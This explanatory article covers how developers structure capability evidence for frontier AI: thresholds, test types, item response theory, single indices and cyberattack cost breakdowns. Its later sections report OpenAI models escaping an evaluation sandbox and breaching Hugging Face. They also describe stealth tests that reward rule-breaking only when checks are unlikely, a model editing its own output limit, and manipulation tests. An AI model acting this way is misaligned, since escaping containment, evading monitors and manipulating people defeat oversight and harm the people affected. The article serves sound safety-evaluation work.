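# Structuring capability evidence for frontier AI: profiles, alert and critical thresholds, and errors in both directions

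## What capability evidence is and what it is used to decide

Capability evidence is the collection of test results, expert findings and records of use that an AI developer uses to judge what a model can do. Developers gather it mainly to decide whether a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable of its day, needs stronger safeguards before the company's own staff use it or the public gets access. They may have to make this decision from dozens of results that support different answers. For example, the model may beat specialists at written biology questions, fail half of its hacking exercises and refuse to attempt some tests.

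OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026 over a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a few days of internal tests had shown a large advance in programming and cybersecurity. From these results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. This was weaker than concluding that Astra had reached that level, but it was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated September 1, concludes after further tests that Astra did meet the level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released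 the model with stronger protections, which are described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

### The basic concepts

A threat model describes who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. For example, a small criminal group with little technical skill could use a model to black out a large region through a series of break-ins to the computers that run its electricity grid. The harm is usually severe. OpenAI's rules for such risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

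A capability evaluation tests what a model can do with tools, time and good prompting, not what it tends to do. For example, a tester might connect the model to a replica of a grid operator's network and count how often it gets in. A model that would never attempt a break-in unasked can still score high, and that score matters because criminals will ask it to break in.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. If the model gets into the replica network once in ten attempts with a plain instruction, but six times in ten with better tools and more computing time, the higher figure is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. OpenAI tests at its highest settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's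 ability because people keep finding better techniques after release.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it, and the usual comparison is internet access alone. If one in twenty groups could reach a power grid's controls with a search engine and three in twenty could with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A capable model does not always give much uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that explains uranium enrichment but doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so the person knows more but is hardly closer to a weapon.

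A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capability from turning into harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and using a monitor to cut off any account that starts probing grid software. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can strip out the refusals.

A critical threshold is the capability level at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. In the grid example, it might be the point at which the unskilled group could complete the whole attack with the model's help. No test measures that point directly, so developers have to choose a measurable score to represent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in Google DeepMind's approach to misuse.

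An alert threshold is set below the critical threshold, so that crossing it signals that the critical threshold may be reached before the next full assessment. For the grid, a developer might set it at the point where the model can breach the operator's outer defences but can't reach the controls. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that crosses an alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan. Most such plans focus on stronger safeguards, but if the critical level still looks distant, the company may just adjust the alert threshold instead.

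A false positive is a finding that a model has reached a threshold when it has not, perhaps because the replica network was easier to enter than any real one. A false negative is a finding that a model is below a threshold it has reached, perhaps because the testers gave it too little time.

False positives and false negatives both do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had found that Astra had the capability; if that finding had been wrong, the limits would have kept tools from defenders without any safety benefit. A false negative can do more damage because it can prevent later safety checks. Google DeepMind deems a model that has reached none of its capability levels acceptable for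 further development and release, so a model wrongly judged to be below those levels would skip the reviews of safeguards for them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, concludes that developers may send too many models for further assessment rather than too few, because a missed capability has worse consequences than additional testing. This is easy to accept when the alternative to a miss is another round of tests. It is harder to judge whether a miss is also worse than months of unneeded restrictions on a useful model, which depends on the harm and on how likely each error is.

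### Kinds of evidence, from cheap to realistic

Multiple-choice tests cost the least to run, because a computer can mark them, and testers can repeat them on every new version of a model. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These tests can show whether a model has the background knowledge that a harmful project would draw on. A high score doesn't show whether anyone could put that knowledge to use, but a low score is some reassurance if the model answered as well as it could.

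Open-ended questions require the model to compose its own answer, which a person or another model marks against a rubric. They can show whether the model can produce an explanation or a plan that someone could follow. They suit problems such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, one of the subjects that domain experts included in OpenAI's biological tests.

In an automated agent task, the model receives tools and a goal, and software checks whether it reached the goal. The standard cyber version is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text inside a deliberately insecure system. Agent tasks can show whether a model can carry out a series of steps by itself, not just describe them. However, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that capture-the-flag exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks.

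In expert red teaming, specialists try to obtain dangerous help from the model and compare it with what is already available. They can judge whether the help is accurate, complete and new to someone who knows the field, even on questions that a test with a prewritten answer key doesn't cover. The work takes weeks, and qualified specialists are hard to find.

Controlled trials compare how participants perform with and without the model, using a separate group for each. A trial can measure uplift directly, while the cheaper tests only allow a guess at it. CSIS reports two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities. If, for illustration, one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would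 mean a little over half succeeded in the other group.) In the other study, 153 participants did physical laboratory work, and access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of stages.

The laboratory result deserves weight because it is closer to the harm that people worry about, and it is a good reason to distrust claims about laboratory ability that are based on a written test. But "no significant effect" in a trial of that size doesn't rule out a modest one, and the models were more than a year old by the time CSIS wrote about them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a trial can also overstate the risk, because it gives participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

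The last kind of evidence is records of real use, which include misuse that a company detects, incidents, and what outsiders manage to do with a released model. These records can show what happens outside tests, where the motives and obstacles are real. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats the episode as evidence about capability as well as control, because the models carried out much of the attack without human direction. The drawback of such records is that they arrive late. OpenAI notes in a footnote that developers may need safeguards against new kinds of severe harm before any such harm has occurred.

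No developer runs the whole range of tests on every model. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a comparison with earlier models, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days and is often enough for a model behind the frontier. Testing for the particular skills whose absence experts think holds attackers back takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Trials that simulate large parts of an attack cost so much that the Forum suggests they may work best as a periodic check on the overall risk from AI models, rather than as a test of each release. Developers can then apply that overall estimate to representative models. OpenAI similarly runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model that falls under its framework. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets a score beforehand that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" such as red teaming or laboratory studies follow where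 the company's safety advisers want more evidence.

### From evidence to a verdict

The companies use different names for the stages, but the reasoning runs in roughly this order:

1. Developers and outside experts build a threat model and identify the steps at which a model's help would matter.
2. Testers measure the relevant capabilities and keep the results apart. The set of separate results is the model's capability profile.
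3. They compare each result with the alert threshold and the critical threshold for that risk.
4. They ask how far to trust the comparison: how often would these tests flag a harmless model, or pass a dangerous one?
5. Domain experts judge what the scores leave out, such as whether a model's laboratory advice would work.
6. The developer reaches a verdict: the model has reached the threshold, it is below it, or the evidence cannot rule the threshold out.
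7. The verdict holds until something changes, such as a more capable version or a better way of drawing out the model's abilities, and then the assessment starts again.

In practice, the process is less orderly than the list. Different tests run in parallel, and a late trial may overturn an assumption in the threat model. Choosing the tasks and the score that stands for a threshold also requires judgement, well before the fifth step. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

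The conclusion that needs the most care is that a model lacks the capability to cause a harm, so its developer need not add safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" argument. It holds only if the tasks represent the threat, the chosen score matches the threshold, and the testers got about as much out of the model as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is naive to infer that outsiders cannot misuse a model just because its developer could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort.

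### Who publishes assessments, and why

Most published assessments come from developers, working under safety policies they wrote. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy sets thresholds and procedures in advance, and the results for a particular model then appear in a system card or a separate report. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intent).

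OpenAI says it publishes to be accountable, so that the public, governments and other companies can trust that it follows its own rules. But the developer defines the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the outcome and may redact what it publishes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers at least keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model. Government bodies provide outside checks. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models and publishes its own findings. The EU now also has legal duties for the most capable models, with a Code of Practice on how to meet them.

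Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "Critical" differently. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are its main thresholds, the levels at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two levels. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open unprecedented ones. A model at OpenAI's High level already needs strong safeguards before release, and in biology and chemistry Google DeepMind's "critical" level resembles OpenAI's High level more than its Critical level. OpenAI's wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

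The word "tracked" causes similar confusion. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are fields of risk, such as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, introduced in April 2026, are thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Like alert thresholds, these levels sit below the critical level, but they differ in marking a smaller harm rather than the approach of a larger one.

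## Measuring several capabilities separately instead of giving one score

An average lets strength in one field make up for weakness in another. If one model scores 90% on biology, 30% on hacking exercises and 60% on persuasion, and a second scores 60% on all three, both average 60%. If the developer's alert threshold for biology is 80%, the first model has crossed it and the second has not, but the average hides this difference. A capability profile shows it by reporting each score separately.

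Average scores are also misleading within a single field, because they depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for school students. That score does little to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the same competition, even one that is plainly very easy or very hard. They also discuss Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of a set of science questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would lower its average below 40% without any change in the model. The capability needed to reach a threshold set as an average score would likewise change whenever somebody edited the test.

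### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, deals with this by giving the test-taker and the task positions on the same scale. Its common two-parameter form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A task's difficulty is the ability at which the formula gives a model a 50% chance of solving it.

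If a task has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, the exponent for a model of ability 2 is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the model's chance of success is 1/1.22, or 82%. A model of ability 1 has a 50% chance, and a model of ability 0 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the strongest of the three models would succeed 62% of the time and the weakest 38%, so a tester would need many more such tasks to tell those two apart.

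Statisticians estimate a model's ability from its passes and failures because they can't observe it directly. Suppose a model passes a task of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 2, both with discrimination 1.5. This pattern would occur 67% of the time if the model's ability were 1, and 48% of the time if it were 0 or 2. The best estimate is therefore 1, though two tasks leave a wide margin of error. With a large table of results, software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a model hardly affect its estimate, so testers need plenty of tasks near its level.

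To build a profile, testers can run this calculation once per capability, which gives a separate θ for biology, cybersecurity and so on. However, the quality of the estimates depends on the set of models used. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the rankings unstable. This is a concern at the frontier, where there are few models and many are closely related. Costa recommends fixing the testing conditions as well as choosing a good formula, and cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has combined item response models with fixed agent software and fixed computing budgets.

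### Reading a level off a success curve

A simpler method needs results from only one model. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, described it in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). The testers start with tasks already sorted into difficulty levels. They run each task several times, because models perform inconsistently, and calculate the success rate at each level. As difficulty increases, the success rate usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that value.

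Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 0% of attempts at levels 1 to 5. With a 10% cut-off and straight lines between the points, its level is 4.5. With a 50% cut-off, the same results give 3.25. Two developers could therefore report very different levels for the same model, and readers could not tell why unless both stated their cut-offs.

The right cut-off depends on the threat, and a low one makes sense where an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a 10% chance per attempt would give about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Real attempts often fail for the same reason each time, and a failed break-in may alert the defenders, so this calculation overstates the attacker's chances in many cases.

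Irregular concedes that turning a curve into one number loses information, but defends doing so because decisions need a number. It produces a separate number for each capability, which matters because a threat can usually come about through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum levels. Evaluators derive these minimums from the steps of an attack. A model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in any one combination.

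Suppose there are two routes into a company's network. One requires phishing (tricking staff by email) at level 3 and lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) at level 2. The other requires exploitation (using a software flaw to get in) at level 4 and lateral movement at level 2. A model with phishing at 1, exploitation at 4 and lateral movement at 2 can take the second route. A model with phishing at 4, exploitation at 2 and lateral movement at 1 can't take either, even though both models have the same average level, 2.33.

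The method's weak point is sorting tasks into levels. One team's level 4 hacking task may be another team's level 3, and neither rating has any obvious relation to level 4 in biology.

### Scales based on what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to make difficulty levels less arbitrary by writing down what each level means. Of their 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. For example, a question that asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

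OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Their levels and GPT-4o's had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people would, though both could be wrong in the same way about what makes a question hard for a model.

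The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model on one scale, they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted its success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3. This number is calculated from one model's results alone, so, unlike in item response theory, it doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison.

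Measuring tasks and models in the same units makes it possible to explain why a model fails. In one of their examples, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing the averages would have led them to predict an easy success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

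To test how well this works in general, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier for each model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks.

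The last comparison matters most for safety, since a developer wants to know how a model will do on attacks that no test contains. An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but far from reliable. The average can also overstate how well the method works for frontier models. For GPT-4o, the score fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute much of the general decline to gaps in their questions, which included very few at level 5 or above. They also left out images, robotics and most agent tasks. None of the 18 scales directly measures weapons or hacking skill, so a developer would have to add scales before using the method for a critical threshold.

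*Nature* published a version of the study on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's summary of the published work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number calls for caution because it appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 from the 2025 version, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and applies to familiar tasks.

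### The case for a single index

Eighteen scales may be more than anyone needs. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number might capture most of the information. The best-known attempt at such a number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that links a model's index value to its expected score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the index combines many benchmarks, researchers can use it to compare an old model with a new one even after the old model's tests have become too easy.

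Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. When Epoch AI compared rankings from different benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories. Part of this correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages, since a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test.

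Researchers measure the overlap by applying principal component analysis or factor analysis to a table of models and their benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the largest share of the variation between models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis does something similar after setting aside variation specific to a single test. High correlations between benchmarks guarantee a large first component. If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10 = 73% of the variance, even though each benchmark also measures something of its own.

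Studies from before 2025 are now only of historical interest because they covered much weaker models. Their results also conflicted. According to the ADeLe Team, the group behind the 18 scales, one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. Ilić and Gignac (2024), as cited in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), also found one dominant factor.

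Newer studies have not settled how many dimensions capability has. Krakauer analysed five general benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked only at cybersecurity. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) both kept several dimensions. Epoch AI published its own analysis as *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

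| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024; history) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | One factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Maimon and colleagues (2025) | 60 models, 44 tasks | Eight factors, chosen partly to reach 85% of the variance |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component about half; second "borderline significant" |
| *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) | Common benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and instruction following | Four dimensions |
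| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) | 10 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks | First component 95% |

The two highest shares come from the smallest samples and narrow sets of tests, so they are weak evidence about capabilities in general. The cybersecurity result suggests that one score may be enough to rank models on the existing cyber benchmarks, but it provides no evidence about whether models that are better at hacking are also better at biology.

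The first component's share of the variance can also change as models change. When Krakauer split the models by release date and used four benchmarks, this share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The drop would be consistent with newer reasoning models having begun to specialise, but the last group contains only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

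A deeper problem is that all these studies measure differences between models. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability shared by nearly every model of a generation, or missing from nearly all of them, produces no differences and so can't appear as a factor. This considerably weakens the case for using a single index to assess danger. A dangerous ability is likely to be missing from every model until one acquires it, and analyzing the earlier models could not have revealed it as a separate dimension.

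Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. One is that a single underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. The other is that the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the explanations have different implications for safety testing. If the first is right, a model's general index is a good guide to untested dangerous skills. If the second is right, those skills depend on what the developer happened to train for, so somebody has to test them directly.

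Epoch's second component is a small piece of evidence for separate abilities. It gives positive weight to computer use and office work, and negative weight to video, other visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and GPT-5 was among the lowest. Epoch connects the pattern with Anthropic's focus on coding agents, but doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

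### Whether a small remainder can decide a harm

Defenders of separate scales reply that the variance an index leaves unexplained may be small and still determine whether a particular harm is feasible. Suppose an index explains 90% of the variance between models on some dangerous skill. The unexplained part then has a typical size of √0.1, or about 0.32, standard deviations of that skill across models. Suppose also that the critical threshold is 0.3 of these standard deviations above the level the index predicts for a new model. If the unexplained part is normally distributed, the model has about a 17% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the index explains only half of the variance, the chance is about 34%.

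When the threshold is one standard deviation above the prediction, those chances fall to less than 0.1% and about 8%. So a good index can be enough to dismiss a model far below a threshold, which supports screening models behind the frontier with general comparisons that take little effort. It isn't enough for a model close to the threshold, where a one-in-six chance of missing a dangerous skill would be hard to defend.

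An index is also unlikely to explain 90% of the variation in any particular dangerous skill. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Squaring a correlation gives the rough share of variation explained, which is about 81% for the median benchmark and only 21% for the lowest. Each of these benchmarks is part of the index, which raises its correlation. A test of laboratory planning or network intrusion from outside the index could correlate with it less strongly.

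Specialised models are the clearest exception. Epoch AI says they may receive a low index value despite being very capable in their own field. General models also differ from one another, though less extremely. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with almost identical ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that their skill profiles differed substantially. Epoch's second component is more relevant to a real threat, because an automated hacker needs to operate a computer over many steps. Two models with the same general capability could differ in their ability to do this.

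However, some of the remainder is noise, which weakens the reply. In Epoch AI's analysis, the components after the second were about as large as random data would produce. A developer who treats every departure from the index as a real skill will raise false alarms. Repeating the test on fresh tasks helps to separate skill from luck, since a lucky result usually won't recur. With that precaution, the reply holds for models near a threshold, where developers have to make the difficult decisions.

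### What a profile must report besides scores

Separate scores can still mislead if nobody records how the testers produced them. Costa audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 12, 2026, using 62 selected systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 recorded events such as releases, results and corrections. He wrote the audit for people who predict when AI will reach milestones, but it also applies to capability profiles, because an alert threshold depends on a prediction of how fast models will improve.

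Costa asks forecasters to state exactly what they are trying to measure and for which tasks and systems. They should also name the exact model, the agent software and tools around it, the computing budget, and the person or model that judged the answers. The software, tools, budget, and judge can each change a score even when the model stays the same. If a profile showed a model's cyber score from a large computing budget beside its biology score from a small one, it would give a false picture of the model's strengths.

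Results also depend on the version of the test. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. After METR revised its set of tasks, Costa compared the seven systems that had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, so when the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (2 to the power of 1.206). With only seven systems, the plausible range for that factor is about 2.0 to 2.6. A developer who had set a threshold on the old version would have to recalculate it.

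A profile should also show its gaps. Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. The missing training estimates all belonged to closed models, so the gaps were not random. Epoch's component analysis filled in missing benchmark scores from similar models. This is reasonable for a statistical overview but would be a mistake for a safety decision, because an estimated biology score would hide that nobody had tested the model on biology.

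Readers also need to know how many independent sources produced the results. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 main quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results are useful, but a flaw in the shared tasks or scoring could affect all of them, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among results from separate teams. The same is true of a profile in which one company wrote every test.

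Costa's last requirement is a plan, fixed in advance, for checking forecasts against later results. Developers could do the same with profiles by recording what each one implies about untested tasks and then running those tasks. The audit is a preprint by one author and covers only a hand-picked sample of public evidence. Developers hold private results that might fill some of the gaps. Costa also reviewed 56 other sources for better measures and identified 16 kinds, from reliability to studies of real workplaces, but concluded that none could serve as a single replacement score.

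## From a threat model to the skills that need testing

A profile's usefulness depends on which capabilities it lists. To choose them, testers identify the steps in a threat model that hold attackers back, then write tests for the skills those steps require.

Which skills need testing depends heavily on who the attacker is. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, give the example of an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system. The official worries about software developers attacking the critical infrastructure that employs them. These developers can already program and know their employer's network, so the official would learn little from tests of programming or of research on the target. They lack the skill of spreading from one computer to others without setting off alarms. If the official worried about outsiders instead, research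 on the target would be worth testing. In general, Gekker and colleagues advise testing capabilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, that make up the hardest part of the work, or that let an attack grow to a much larger scale.

### Pricing the phases of a cyberattack

One way to find bottlenecks is to estimate what past attacks would cost to repeat. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) does this for 13 attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. Each had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. The paper divides each attack into seven phases, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

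Ten offensive security specialists at Google then each assessed two attacks. For every phase, they estimated the days of work and direct spending a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Two specialists gave estimates for each of seven attacks, while for six others one specialist gave an estimate and a second commented on it. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

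| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious file or tool | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
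| Command and control | Sets up a channel to steer it remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% |

An expensive phase matters most if AI can take over much of it. For its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind therefore also estimated what proportion of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. If phase i takes a share sᵢ of the cost, and AI automates a proportion aᵢ of that phase at negligible cost, the attack becomes cheaper by:

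saving = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s₇a₇

With the average shares in the table, automating half of weaponization would save 18% of the cost (0.36 × 0.5), while automating all of installation would save 3%. This is a good reason to spend more testing effort on weaponization than on installation.

The estimates are rough, though. One attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raised the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. A phase that makes up a small share of the cost also isn't necessarily easy. Installation may take a Google specialist a few days and still defeat an amateur, who would gain a great deal from a model that could do it. This matters because most developers' cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

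Turning phases into skills took further judgement. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 records of attempted AI use in cyberattacks to help choose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They then selected 50 hacking exercises that tested the bottlenecks in these attacks and grouped the results under four skills: gathering information, developing malware, exploiting vulnerabilities, and operational security (staying hidden).

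The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now far behind the frontier, but its results show why the grouping is useful. It solved 11 of the 50 exercises, and that total alone would have hidden the difference between its 40% success rate on operational security and its 6% success rate on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers suggest that the operational security exercises may have been easier for the model because they relied less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, part of the difference came from the format of the exercises.

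Eight months later, Google DeepMind's four key skills were reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. The Frontier Model Forum lists six skills that developers currently test, including social engineering (tricking people into compromising their own security), which is not one of Google DeepMind's four. Both lists draw on the same seven-phase scheme, so starting from an established threat model doesn't determine which tests to run. Omissions are also easy to overlook, because an untested skill produces no low score.

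### Stealth, situational awareness and manipulation

Researchers can break down the long record of past cyberattacks and estimate their costs. Harm from a misaligned model had no comparable record when Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, so the company derived the relevant skills from an argument. It relied on a 2025 paper in which Phuong and colleagues identify three main ways for such a model to cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and sabotaging decisions. According to the argument, the model would need basic situational awareness, meaning it could work out and use the relevant details of its own set-up, and stealth, meaning it could get around oversight as well as the best humans can.

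The situational awareness tests often require the model to notice that it can change its own circumstances. In "Max Tokens", a settings file limits the model to very short outputs, but its task needs long ones, so it has to find the limit and edit the file. The stealth tests give the model a devious objective that it must reach without raising suspicion. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by ignoring the rules, but another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model must work out how the checks operate and break the rules only when the gain outweighs the risk of a penalty.

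Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. (Google DeepMind gives the number of stealth tests as five in one passage and four elsewhere.) If the argument is right, a model that falls short on either ability stays below the critical level. But a model needs top human-level stealth only if somebody is watching it closely. A model with broad permissions and little supervision could do damage with much less stealth.

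For harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind separated propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, or how well it changes what people believe and do. In its automated propensity test, one chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, Gemini played the adviser, and software counted manipulative cues in the conversation. Google DeepMind instructed Gemini either to help the user decide or to argue for a particular position, with the option of using manipulative techniques it was given.

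The efficacy test had 610 participants, whom the company recruited online in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Participants rated their opinions before and after. The researchers recorded whether participants were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause, and compared the odds of a change between the groups.

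Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade. Both models beat the flashcards on most measures, but the study found no significant difference between the models. Google DeepMind bases its verdict mainly on efficacy because its threshold concerns misuse.

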